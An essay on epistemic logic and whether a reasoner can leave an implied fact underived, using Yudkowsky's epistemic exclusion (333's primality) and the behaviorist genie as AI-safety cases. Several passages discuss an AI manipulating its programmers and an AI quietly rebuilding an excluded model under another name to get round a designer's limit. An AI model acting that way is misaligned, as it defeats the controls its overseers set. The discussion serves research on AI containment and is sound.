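# Whether a Capable Reasoner Can Avoid Deriving Knowledge Its Existing Knowledge Implies

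## The question and the basic concepts

Every body of knowledge has consequences that nobody has drawn yet. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can work out whether 333 is a prime number (a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself), but may never do so. Could a very capable reasoner never derive one such consequence, yet still reason well about everything close to it? The question belongs partly to logic and partly to epistemology and psychology. It also arises in AI safety, which is where the number 333 comes from.

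In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how anyone could build a really good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 was prime. He defines an epistemic exclusion as a hypothetical limit on an AI that keeps it from modeling some chosen part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to a class of models too crude for the best possible predictions. He added that nobody had yet investigated how to make such a limit last in a system able to change itself. He considered it an obvious obstacle that most facts are linked to many others.

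Many ordinary calculations reveal that 333 is not prime. One is casting out nines, an old way of checking sums by adding up digits. Since 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, the number 333 equals 3 × 99 + 3 × 9 plus the sum of its digits, which is 9. Nine divides each of these terms, so it divides 333. A mathematician who checks 333 + 418 = 751 by this method replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which is right. But writing down that 0 amounts to writing down that 333 is not prime. Yudkowsky wondered whether the mathematician would have to ignore the procedure whenever 333 turned up as a decimal number. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) raises the same problem, because the product is 300 + 30 + 3, or 333, which shows that 3 is a divisor.

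If a designer blocks both routes, the mathematician can still work out that 3 × 112 = 336 and subtract 3 to get 333, which shows that 333 is a multiple of 3. A student might also ask how many primes there are below 340. The answer is 68, but a mathematician who doesn't know whether 333 is prime, and is right about every other number, can answer only "68 or 69", which would be strange for an expert. If the student then looks up the total, the mathematician can subtract the 68 primes already known and conclude that 333 is not prime. Each further block either leaves another way to derive the fact or removes another ordinary ability.

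### What a reasoner knows and what follows from it

A statement is a logical consequence of some premises if it cannot be false while they are all true. For example, "333 is not prime" follows from the definition of a prime and the equation 3 × 111 = 333, which itself follows from the rules of multiplication. The deductive closure of a set of statements is that set together with everything that follows logically from it. The closure of the ordinary rules of arithmetic includes the correct answer to whether any given whole number is prime. This closure is infinite, so no physical reasoner could write it all out.

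Logical omniscience is the idealized condition of believing every logical truth and every consequence of one's beliefs. No person is in that condition, but the standard formal treatment of knowledge implies that everyone is, because it counts an agent as knowing any statement that is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. *Epistemic Logic* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. The hen in the yard clucks all the time, so Zoe knows about the hen. The dog, if there is one, never barks, so her information is compatible with both a world with a dog and a world without one, and she does not know which she is in.

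Now put 333 in place of the dog. If the rules of arithmetic hold in every possible world, there is no world in which 333 is prime, and so no pair of worlds for Zoe to be undecided between. In the model she knows that 333 is not prime even if she has never heard of primes. A single principle covers the general case:

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

In words, an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. If the mathematician is such an agent, no exclusion is possible as long as the premises stay. This answer is not very informative, though, because the model reaches it by leaving out the work of deduction. The model can represent only ignorance that comes from missing evidence.

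Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book gave the field its possible-worlds approach, noticed the gap between this picture and ordinary talk about knowledge: "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the statements are complicated. His first remedy was to change the vocabulary. If q follows from what a person knows, he called q "defensible" for that person and the denial of q "indefensible", so that nobody need call the person irrational for not having noticed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that "indefensible" faults a proposition when the problem is the person's limited powers. Still, the terms usefully distinguish failing to notice a consequence from denying it. A mathematician who has never checked whether 333 is prime has made no mistake, but one who announces that it is prime has made one, which a colleague could prove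 from premises the mathematician already accepts.

The terms now in common use come from computer scientists, who follow *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) in separating what is implicit in an agent's beliefs from what the agent explicitly holds. Applied to knowledge, implicit knowledge is whatever follows from what a reasoner knows, and explicit knowledge is what the reasoner actually holds and can use. Formal models differ on what it takes to turn one into the other. For instance, anyone who can multiply knows implicitly that 333 is not prime, but most people probably didn't know it explicitly until they saw the example.

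The line between explicit and implicit knowledge is less clear in practice. Kaplan and Schubert's *A computational model of belief* (2000) draws it at conscious effort. Most people who can answer "Is twelve a prime number?" will say they have known the answer for years, even if the question never came up before. If asked whether 97 is prime, or whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins are equally long, they have to stop and work it out. The longer that takes, the less inclined they are to say they already knew. By this test, 333 is like twelve for someone who adds up digits at a glance, but more like 97 for someone who tries one divisor after another. As a reasoner becomes more skilled, more of its implicit knowledge becomes explicit without noticeable effort, which makes it harder to keep a particular item implicit.

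Limits on inference can also be too strict. Kaplan and Schubert complain that many logics designed to eliminate omniscience rule out too much. These logics can no longer predict that a person who believes Fido is a terrier, and that terriers are dogs, believes Fido is a dog. A reasoner that did not take even steps of that size would not learn about 333, but it could not do mathematics either.

The last term is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which allows for states between knowing and having no idea. About one in six whole numbers near 333 is prime, and all primes of that size are odd, so a person who had noticed only that 333 is odd might sensibly give a credence of about one third to its being prime. Standard probability theory does not permit this. Halpern and Pucella (2007) explain why in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, using the same kind of case, a formula stating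 that the probability that a number n is prime is 1/3. The standard approach spreads probability over the worlds the agent considers possible, and a statement's probability is the total for the worlds where it is true. Logically equivalent statements are true in the same worlds, so they must get the same probability. Assuming again that arithmetic holds in all these worlds, "333 is prime" is true in none of them and gets 0, just like "1 = 2". Halpern and Pucella accept that result if the probability is objective. If it represents the agent's own view, they think it is wrong to require the same probability for equivalent statements, since the agent may not recognise the equivalence.

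### Five ways of not knowing

"The mathematician does not know whether 333 is prime" can describe at least five different situations.

- The mathematician lacks the premises. Perhaps nobody ever explained what a prime is. Zoe's ignorance about the dog is of this kind.
- The mathematician has every premise and has not derived the conclusion from them.
- The mathematician is not confident of the conclusion, and gives it a credence somewhere short of certainty.
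- The mathematician is not attending to it. They worked it out at school, could say so if anyone asked, and are thinking about something else.
- The mathematician knows perfectly well, and does not act on the fact or disclose it.

The question about exclusion concerns both derivation and confidence. These often go together, but a reasoner can have one without the other. A pupil who hears from a trusted teacher that 333 is not prime is confident of it without having derived it, while a tired accountant may finish a long calculation and have little confidence in the result. Both matter, because blocking every proof that 333 is not prime would achieve very little if the reasoner's credence in that claim still rose to 0.99.

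The other situations are easier to bring about, but each falls short. Someone who lacks the premises is ignorant for an ordinary reason, and usually also lacks much other knowledge that depends on them. Someone who knows a fact but isn't attending to it will recall it at the first reminder. Never attending to a subject at all is different, since it could be a way of never deriving anything about it. A person who keeps a secret still knows it, and it can continue to shape what they infer and plan even if they never mention it.

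It also matters whether the reasoner cannot reach the missing conclusion or abstains, meaning that it could take the step and does not. As an example of inability, Halpern and Pucella mention the adversaries that security researchers reason about, who have limited computing power and cannot factor a large composite number. With 333 the step takes about a second, so a capable mathematician who never takes it must either be abstaining or have something in its construction that stops it. Yudkowsky's definition allows for both, since an excluded subject is one that the AI does not model and, if the exclusion is to be reflectively stable (meaning that an agent able to change itself would choose to keep it), does not want to model.

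An exclusion also differs from a general limit on reasoning in how much else is missing. A child who has not learned division does not know whether 333 is prime, and does not know about 331, 335 or 337 either. That is a general limit. An exclusion has to be selective, so the mathematician knows that 331 and 337 are prime and that 335 is 5 × 67, but does not know whether 333 is prime. All human beings have general limits, as does every machine with finite memory and time. These limits show that some consequences go underived, but that is far from showing that a designer could choose which ones. The conclusions that reasoners miss because of general limits are mostly hard to reach, whereas it is easy to work out whether 333 is prime.

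### Two demands that pull against each other

The target conclusion is the proposition that the reasoner is meant not to derive. The nearby questions are those that share premises or methods with it and that the reasoner must still answer. An exclusion succeeds only if the target conclusion stays unknown to the reasoner and the reasoner answers the nearby questions well. Each demand is easy to meet alone. Something that cannot reason at all meets the first, since it does not know whether 333 is prime, and any competent mathematician can meet the second by checking sums and counting primes. Meeting both is difficult because the premises and methods that produce good answers to the nearby questions also lead to the target conclusion.

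In a second example, about the physical world, Yudkowsky asked how one would make an AI that was really good at predicting everything else but did not know or want to know what was inside your basement. Even if nobody told it about the basement, such a system would have evidence of what is down there from the electricity bill, the boxes that go down the stairs and do not come back up, and the plumber's van in the drive. Next month's electricity bill also depends partly on whether there is a freezer in the basement, so knowing whether there is one would help the system predict the bill more accurately.

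Yudkowsky guessed that many naive solutions would fail because the AI would form something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose, since this would improve its predictions about everything else. For example, its calculations might include an unlabelled quantity that rises and falls as a freezer's power use would. Similarly, if the mathematician is forbidden to use the word "prime", it may still remember that 333 chairs go into three equal rows. An exclusion therefore has to cover anything that serves the same purpose as the target conclusion, under any name, and it is hard to say in advance what that includes.

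The premises about 333 imply the answer, so the danger is that the reasoner will derive it. The evidence about the basement may never prove anything, but the reasoner's credence could still rise towards certainty as more bills arrive.

Both demands are also stricter than most real cases would require, as Yudkowsky concedes. Anyone who builds an exclusion for a practical reason will have some level of exclusion in mind that is good enough, and that level may not require perfect predictions about everything else combined with none about the excluded subject. His own practical example is a "behaviorist genie", a genie in this literature being an AI that carries out orders. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes it as an AI that designers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The hope is to avoid dangers such as an AI that manipulates its programmers,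 or one that simulates people in such detail that the simulations could themselves suffer. The system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. Both demands are looser here than in the basement case, because the system could presumably keep a crude picture of human beings, for instance that they sleep at night and use doors, and it would predict less well wherever people are involved.

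The concession helps less in the case of 333. Whether 333 is prime is a yes-or-no question, so a designer can't permit a rough answer, and only the mathematician's credence can come in degrees. Most of the room for imprecision is in the answers to nearby questions. A mathematician that gives up casting out nines and answers "68 or 69" when asked for the number of primes below 340 is worse than its colleagues, but it might be good enough for many purposes.

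## Whether premises oblige a reasoner to infer

A mathematician who knows arithmetic and has no opinion about 333 might seem to be making a mistake, even if a harmless one. If so, anyone who builds an exclusion is building an irrational reasoner. The argument for that view is short:

1. Rational belief is closed under known implication. In other words, anyone who believes some premises and knows that they imply a conclusion ought to believe the conclusion.
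2. The reasoner sees that its premises imply the target conclusion.
3. So a reasoner that does not believe the target conclusion is at fault.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But philosophers have argued against one of them, the closure rule, for forty years, and the other, that the reasoner sees the implication, is often false.

### Implication and inference

The best-known attack on the closure rule is Harman's *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Harman points out that implication is a relation among statements, whereas inference is a change in what somebody believes, which can involve dropping beliefs as well as adding them. Modus ponens, the principle that p and "if p then q" together imply q, is not about belief and holds without exception, but the corresponding advice to believe q whenever you believe p and "if p then q" has exceptions.

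Sometimes q is absurd, and it is better to give up a premise. An accountant whose ledger implies that the firm sold minus forty chairs should look for a wrong entry. In other cases q is acceptable, but there is no point in believing it. Minds are finite, and Harman thinks it would be irrational to fill one's memory with as many consequences as possible, a principle he calls clutter avoidance.

Neither exception gives an exclusion much support. Nobody has any reason to drop the premises about 333, which are the definition of a prime and the rules of multiplication. Clutter avoidance excuses a mathematician who never thinks about 333, but it equally excuses one who never thinks about 331 or 337, so it cannot justify singling out 333.

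Harman also limits the principle of clutter avoidance to explicit beliefs. Anything these obviously imply, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, takes up no extra room in memory. An expert at casting out nines may believe implicitly, in the same way, that 333 is not prime. If so, the principle gives the expert a reason not to store that belief separately, but the expert still has it.

Harman's discussion of a story by Lewis Carroll is more useful to the designer. A tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept Z, which follows from them. Achilles gets it to agree that if A and B are true then so is Z, and then to accept further logical principles, but it still won't accept Z. Harman agrees with the usual moral that premises are not enough without a disposition to draw conclusions from them. So a reasoner could hold every premise about 333 and never draw the conclusion, without contradicting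 itself. The tortoise seems perverse because it refuses Z after Achilles has presented it, and would not seem so if it had never come across Z.

### Which norms forbid restraint

Harman suspected that logic has some special bearing on reasoning but could not say what it was. John MacFarlane, in an unpublished 2004 paper, called a general principle that connects facts about what follows from what with norms about what to believe a bridge principle. *Consequence and normative guidance* (Steinberger 2017) sets out and develops MacFarlane's classification of these principles. A bridge principle can state an obligation, a permission or merely a reason, and it can concern believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it. Disbelieving a statement means rejecting it as false, so someone with no view on it neither believes nor disbelieves it. In these terms, restraint means believing the premises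 while having no view on the conclusion.

| Strength of the norm | Believe the conclusion | Do not disbelieve the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Forbids restraint | Allows restraint |
| Permission | Allows restraint | Allows restraint |
| Reason | Counts against restraint, but other reasons can outweigh it | Allows restraint |

Each of these six principles has three versions, making eighteen in all. The versions differ in what the "ought" (or "may", or "has reason to") applies to. In the narrow version, if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. In the wide version, you ought to avoid believing the premises without believing the conclusion, so you can also comply by giving up a premise. In the third version, if you ought to believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. In the 333 example, all three versions require much the same thing, since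 a mathematician ought to believe the premises and can't give one up without getting many nearby questions wrong.

MacFarlane favoured combining an obligation not to disbelieve the conclusion with a reason to believe it. Under these principles, the mathematician must not decide that 333 is prime, and has some reason to conclude that it isn't. The obligation alone would be too lenient. MacFarlane imagines someone who professes to believe A and to believe B but refuses to take a stand on "A and B". This person seems open to criticism, despite disbelieving nothing they shouldn't. A mathematician who writes 3 × 111 = 333 and then declines to say whether 333 is prime does the same.

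Steinberger's own principle is more useful here because it applies only in certain circumstances. If a person believes that some premises imply C, and is considering C or has reasons to consider it, then the person has reasons to believe C, if they believe the premises. The principle doesn't apply to someone who is not considering C and has no reason to. Steinberger later loosens "believes that the premises imply C" to the person's best estimate of what follows, to allow for people who have no concept of logical consequence.

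Without the clause about having reasons to consider C, a philosopher could satisfy the principle while dishonestly avoiding thinking about a damning consequence of their own position. Steinberger adds that these reasons must be independent of the mere fact that C follows, since otherwise a reasoner would again have to consider every trivial consequence. If someone asks the mathematician how many primes there are below 340, the mathematician has an independent reason to consider whether 333 is prime, even though the question isn't directly about 333. Steinberger's principle therefore excuses the mathematician for not working out whether 333 is prime only as long as nobody asks a question whose answer depends on it.

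Steinberger speaks of reasons instead of an obligation because of the preface paradox. Someone who writes a carefully researched book believes each claim in it, but also believes from experience that at least one of them is wrong. So the writer rejects the conjunction of the claims, even though it plainly follows from them, and this seems sensible. The problem arises only with many premises, and Steinberger thinks that when there are few, the reason works almost like a strict obligation.

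The arithmetic behind this is clearer with credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives a principle from Hartry Field, on which a person's credences, written cr, should satisfy the following whenever premises A₁ to Aₙ imply C:

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

For a book of a hundred claims, each with a credence of 0.99, the right-hand side is 99 − 99 = 0, so the author may give the conjunction any credence. But the claim that 333 is not prime follows from only two premises, that 3 × 111 = 333 and that no product of two whole numbers above 1 is prime. If the mathematician gives each premise a credence of 0.99, they must give the conclusion at least 0.98, so a credence of one third that 333 is prime would clearly violate the inequality.

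MacFarlane objected to restricting bridge principles to implications that the reasoner knows about. He argued that people study logic to find out what they already ought to believe, so ignorance of an implication should not cancel the obligation. This is awkward for defenders of restraint, because a reasoner could escape every demand by taking care not to look for implications. Steinberger replies by distinguishing standards for evaluating a set of beliefs, whatever the believer can see, from norms for praising and blaming people or giving them advice they could follow. Closure under all implications might be fine as a standard, though the mathematician and every other human being fall short of it. But it would be odd to blame anyone for falling short, and people can't use advice that depends on an implication they haven't noticed.

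The argument's other premise, that the reasoner sees the implication, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A mathematician can know that arithmetic settles whether 333 is prime without knowing whether it is. To see that the premises imply that 333 is *not* prime, the mathematician must have that statement in mind and must either have found the derivation or have heard from someone reliable that one exists. By then the exclusion has almost failed. The argument therefore works, if at all, only against a reasoner that stops just before the last step, not against one that never began the derivation.

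### Deductive omniscience and closure for knowledge

In the standard model of knowledge, agents already know everything that follows from what they know. Whether this means that reasoners ought to draw those inferences depends on what kind of idealization the model is, a question Robert Stalnaker took up in 1991. Logical omniscience might be a simplification that helps explain real behaviour, like a frictionless plane in physics, or it might be an ideal that people ought to approach. Yap defends the first view in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, comparing the models of epistemic logic to idealized models in science. If Yap is right, mathematicians are not at fault merely because they depart from the model.

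Stalnaker was uneasy about both. He observed that a deductively omniscient agent has no use for deductive reasoning, so the idealization distorts any situation in which somebody is working something out. This seems to me the decisive objection to using the model here, since an exclusion is supposed to prevent a reasoner from working something out. Stalnaker also traced some failures of deduction to beliefs that the mind stores separately. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise thinks the main problem is how agents store and retrieve information. His example is a chess player who knows where every piece can move but has not combined that knowledge.

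Closure for knowledge is disputed separately from closure for rational belief, and Fred Dretske denied it in 1970. In his example, a visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in the zebra pen and knows that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But the visitor has done nothing to rule out a painted mule, which would look the same, so according to Dretske the visitor does not know that the animal isn't one.

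Defenders of closure reply that this leads to very strange statements, such as "She knows it's a zebra, but she doesn't know it's not a painted mule." Some, such as Gail Stine, say the standards for knowledge shift when somebody mentions painted mules, so the visitor knows both things by everyday standards and neither by the stricter ones. I find John Hawthorne's argument harder to escape. "It is a zebra" is obviously equivalent to "It is a zebra and not a painted mule", so someone who knows the first should be able to know the second. And anyone who knows two things are true surely knows each of them. Dretske has to reject one of these steps.

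Still, the case for restraint depends little on whether closure is true. Defenders of closure now prefer the version on which a person who knows p, and competently deduces q from it while still knowing p, thereby comes to know q. That version describes the result of a deduction but doesn't require anyone to make one. Dretske's exceptions to closure wouldn't help the case for restraint much, because they involve far-fetched possibilities that the evidence leaves open, and 3 × 111 = 333 leaves open no possibility that 333 is prime.

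### Questions a reasoner need not ask

The most direct support for not drawing an inference comes from recent work on inquiry. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" comes from a Greek verb for seeking), Friedman (2020) describes spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. During that hour she could learn a great deal about the passers-by or draw out consequences of what she already knows, but she does neither because she would lose count. Her principle is that someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it, and here the means include ignoring good evidence about other things. This conflicts with the familiar view that it is always permissible to believe what one has excellent evidence for.

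So an inquirer sometimes ought to leave consequences underived. But Friedman's reason is attention, and it runs out when the count is finished. Noticing that 333 is a multiple of 3 would spoil very few inquiries. Her principle can also work against an exclusion, since a mathematician who is counting the primes below 340 may have to settle whether 333 is one of them. The same norm that tells the window-counter to ignore the station would then tell the mathematician to take up the target question. (There is also an argument from decision theory that free information is always worth having, though it has exceptions.)

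Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, think that Harman and Friedman apply the norm against clutter to the wrong thing. They conclude that if there is a genuine norm, it governs which questions to ask and consider. Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in your neighbour's umbrella, but another neighbour pesters you about it. You can surely answer yes, even though the answer is useless to you. If you did anything wrong, it was letting the question distract you. They say something similar about the window-counter, who loses focus by wondering whether more people are leaving the station than entering it and then by watching the doors. Forming the belief at the end might take almost no effort.

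One could reply that asking a question gives you an interest in the answer, so the umbrella is no longer clutter. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues don't insist this is wrong, but point out that the norm against clutter would then forbid very little, because anyone could get around it by asking a question.

Other critics doubt that Friedman has found a conflict within epistemology. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical, and *Inquiry and the epistemic* treats them as answering a different type of question from traditional epistemic norms. Haziza, in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, also thinks the two kinds of norm can be reconciled. If Falbo is right, a mathematician could have a good practical reason to avoid 333, such as a promise or a safety rule, but that reason would not change the strength of the evidence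 about 333.

This makes declining to open a question much easier to defend than refusing an implication one has already seen. A geometer who never wonders about 333 breaks only a rule that everyone breaks. But if a colleague has just written 3 × 111 = 333 and hears someone ask whether 333 is prime, the equation they wrote answers the question. They could have a practical reason not to say so, or even to wish they hadn't noticed, but that would not be a reason to doubt the answer. An exclusion that relies on the geometer's position is hard to keep, because anyone who asks the geometer the right nearby question gives them a reason to think about 333.

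## Awareness: leaving a subject out of explicit thought

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, a geometer who has never wondered about 333 is unaware of the question. An agent's awareness is the set of statements or concepts it can explicitly consider. Logicians added awareness to their models in the 1980s because the standard models cannot represent somebody who knows arithmetic but has no view about 333.

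### Why possible worlds make everyone omniscient

In the standard models, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that it cannot rule out. Every statement is either true or false in each world, and anything that follows from the truths in a world is also true there. For example, if "3 × 111 = 333" and "if 3 × 111 = 333, then 333 is not prime" are both true in a world, so is "333 is not prime". The agent therefore knows every consequence of what it knows. It also knows every logical truth, including truths about concepts it has never encountered.

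In 1998 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the model can't represent unawareness, even as an especially deep kind of ignorance, given three plausible conditions. First, if Ann is unaware of a statement, she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Second, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. Third, nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular statement.

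Suppose Ann is unaware of p, and call that fact U. She is also unaware of U, so she does not know that she does not know U. But nobody ever knows a fact like U, so "Ann does not know U" is true in every world. In a standard model, Ann knows whatever is true in every world, so she does know that she does not know U. This contradiction means that Ann cannot be unaware of anything. In *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, Elliott (2018) defends a new model of belief against this result and treats unawareness as an inability to entertain a proposition.

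One way to model an agent that does not explicitly believe everything its beliefs imply is to replace possible worlds with situations, as Levesque did. A situation can support the truth of a statement, its falsity, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a statement if every situation it considers possible supports the statement's truth. It implicitly believes a statement that is true in all the complete, coherent worlds compatible with those situations. If one of the situations supports neither the truth nor the falsity of "333 is prime", the agent need not explicitly believe even that 333 is either prime or not prime.

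Huang and Kwast point out an awkward consequence of Levesque's logic in *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience*. If a mathematician explicitly believes that 3 × 111 = 333 and that, if so, 333 is not prime, but doesn't explicitly believe the conclusion, then the logic requires that the mathematician consider possible a situation in which "3 × 111 = 333" is both true and false. This is a strange thing to attribute to someone who merely hasn't considered whether 333 is prime.

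### The awareness set

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed several logics, including one that treats a mind as a society of smaller minds. Their logic of awareness can keep the ordinary possible worlds and add a list of sentences.

1. Begin with a standard model, and write Kφ when φ is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. This is implicit knowledge.
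2. For each world s, choose a set of sentences A(s), the awareness set. Write Aφ when φ is in it.
3. Write Xφ when both Kφ and Aφ hold. This is explicit knowledge.

In short:

Xφ ↔ (Kφ ∧ Aφ)

The awareness set can be any set of sentences, and whoever builds the model decides what it represents. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo (2006) mention that it could contain the sentences whose basic terms the agent is familiar with, or those whose truth the agent can compute within a given time.

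### Leaving out one sentence

The most precise exclusion puts every sentence in the awareness set except "333 is prime" and "333 is not prime". A model with one world shows that this is consistent. All the truths of arithmetic hold in that world, and it is the only one the mathematician cannot rule out. The mathematician implicitly knows that 333 is not prime, but does not know it explicitly, because the sentence is missing from the awareness set. They explicitly know every other truth of arithmetic, including that there are 68 primes below 340. In the formal model, this meets both demands on an exclusion.

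The problem is that the list is arbitrary. It still contains "333 is not prime, and 2 + 2 = 4". The mathematician implicitly knows this sentence and is aware of it, so they explicitly know it, but they don't explicitly know its first half. The list also contains "if 3 × 111 = 333, then 333 is not prime", so the mathematician explicitly knows both premises of a modus ponens but not its conclusion, much like Lewis Carroll's tortoise. Modus ponens for explicit knowledge fails exactly when the conclusion is one of the two missing sentences.

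A natural repair is to require that anyone who is aware of a compound sentence is also aware of its parts. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, notes that this makes explicit belief closed under implication again. Anyone who explicitly believes a conditional must then be aware of its second half. If they also believe the first half, they implicitly believe the second, and because they are aware of it, they believe it explicitly.

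For a mathematician who is unaware of "333 is not prime", the requirement works in the other direction and removes every sentence containing that sentence from explicit knowledge, including the conjunction with 2 + 2 = 4 and the conditional. Modus ponens then never fails, because the mathematician no longer explicitly knows one of its premises.

However, "333 is composite" stays on the list, although "composite" means "not prime" for any number above 1. The sentence about 333 chairs in three equal rows also stays. In this logic they are separate basic statements, so the designer has to find and delete each one.

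### Leaving out a concept

The designer could instead delete every sentence that uses the concept "prime". This fits an assumption made in much of the literature that people are aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of all the basic statements in it. Removing "2 is prime", "3 is prime" and all the other basic statements about primes therefore also removes every sentence that contains them. The boundary is less arbitrary because it follows a concept. Modus ponens holds without exception for explicit knowledge, and the mathematician reasons perfectly within the smaller language that remains.

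But the smaller language excludes much more than the question of whether 333 is prime. The mathematician also can't consider whether 331 or 337 is prime, or how many primes there are below 340. The language can't express the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, or any encryption method whose description mentions primes. A mathematician limited to this language is more like the child who has not learned division than an expert with one gap in their knowledge.

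The deletion also leaves "3 × 111 = 333" in place, because that equation does not contain the word "prime". A mathematician whose language still includes "product" could ask which whole numbers above 1 are not the product of two smaller whole numbers. Those are the primes, and the mathematician might give them a new name. This problem does not appear in the logic because its basic statements have no inner structure, so deleting "333 is prime" has no connection with multiplication. To stop a real mathematician from rebuilding the concept, the designer would have to remove "product" as well, and most of arithmetic with it.

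A concept that nobody can define from the remaining ones would be a better candidate to leave out. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is meant to leave out minds, and it is unclear whether the concept of a mind can be defined that way.

### Knowing the question without the answer

If explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness, then anyone who is aware of a question already explicitly knows the answer whenever it follows from what they know. Giordani describes somebody who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to find out whether a certain sentence is a theorem. If it is, they implicitly believe it, and they are aware of it because they are working on it. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, they therefore already explicitly believe it, so nobody could work on an unsolved problem of this kind.

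Contradictions cause a similar difficulty. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom, Basic Law V, that led to a contradiction. In the version of the logic that requires consistent beliefs, Frege could never have explicitly believed the axiom.

On this definition, the only way to keep a mathematician from explicitly knowing whether 333 is prime is to keep them from thinking of the question. If a colleague asked "Is 333 prime?", the mathematician would become aware of the question and so would explicitly know the answer.

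In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) object to the definition with an example from a geometry exam. Two students, a and b, look at the same diagram and must answer whether angle x is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof uses the fact that two angles in the diagram add up to 60 degrees. That fact depends on the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Only student a is aware of the rule.

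Both students implicitly know all the facts, including the answer, and both are aware of the statement "angle x is 30 degrees" because the question contains it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, both therefore explicitly know the answer, although student b has no way to reach it.

In Kubono and Tojo's remedy, two worlds look the same to a student if they differ only in statements she is unaware of. She explicitly knows a statement if she is aware of it and it is true in every world that can be reached from the actual world by any number of steps. Each step goes either to a world that looks the same to her or to one she could not rule out if she were in the world where the step starts. Three worlds are enough to model the exam.

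| World | The two angles add up to 60 degrees | Angle x is 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | Yes | Yes |
| v | No | Yes |
| u | No | No |

Student b is unaware of the statement about the two angles, so she cannot tell w from v. Without that statement, the size of angle x is not determined, so nobody in v could rule out u. Student b can therefore get from w to u in two steps, through v. Because angle x is not 30 degrees in u, she does not explicitly know that it is 30 degrees. Student a can tell w from v, so she can reach only w and does explicitly know the answer.

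In this logic explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but having both is no longer enough. Modus ponens continues to hold when a person explicitly knows both premises. What fails is the principle that being aware of a conclusion is sufficient when the premises are only implicit:

(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → (Aψ → Xψ)

This allows for a mathematician who understands the question about 333 but doesn't know the answer. The designer would have to leave out intermediate steps instead of the target, and do so on every route to it. Removing 3 × 111 = 333 doesn't help if the mathematician can still add up the digits, or subtract 3 from 336, and explicitly knows what the result implies.

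The new definition also makes nearby questions harder to answer. Suppose the mathematician who is unaware only of "333 is prime" and its negation can count the primes below 340 only by checking one number after another. By analogy with the exam, there are two worlds in which 333 is prime, one where the total is still 68 and one where it is 69. To this mathematician, the actual world looks the same as the first of these, and in the first nobody could rule out the second. So they do not explicitly know that the total is 68, and can again answer only "68 or 69". Fagin and Halpern's definition gave them the right total without their having to work it out.

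Neither of the two extra worlds is arithmetically possible. Kubono and Tojo allow something similar in geometry by treating its theorems as facts students have learned rather than as truths of logic.

### Knowing that something is missing

If awareness of a sentence requires awareness of every basic statement in it, then no reasoner can explicitly know that it is unaware of a specific fact p. To know this explicitly, it would have to be aware of the sentence "I am unaware of p", and therefore of p.

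People do often know that they are missing something, though. Halpern and Rêgo's example is a primary-care physician who sends a patient to an oncologist. The physician knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient, but not what they are. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo added variables that stand for whole sentences, along with "for all" and "there exists". Agent i can then explicitly know that some sentence lies outside its awareness:

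Xᵢ(∃x ¬Aᵢx)

They also describe an investor and a broker. Both know that a stock index will probably rise tomorrow, but only the broker knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The broker knows which fact the investor is missing. The investor knows only that the broker is aware of some fact that they are not, and doesn't know which fact it is.

Under the usual assumptions, an agent in this logic could not be unsure whether it was aware of everything. The same sentences existed in every world, and the agent's awareness set was the same in all the worlds it considered possible, so either all of those worlds contained a sentence it was unaware of or none did. The logic's inventors corrected this flaw three years later in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009), which gave each world its own language. An agent can now consider possible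 one world whose language contains only sentences it is aware of, and another whose language has extra ones. To the agent, the extra sentences are only labels for things it does not understand, and swapping two of these labels changes nothing the agent knows.

A mathematician with a built-in gap could therefore know, without contradiction, that some fact of arithmetic is missing from their thoughts. The physician's gap is much harder to locate, because a physician who knows little oncology has few clues about what the specialist knows. The mathematician can consider whether 331, 332, 334 and 335 are prime, and anyone who writes these numbers in a row will notice that 333 is missing. The logic cannot represent this clue because its labels carry no content.

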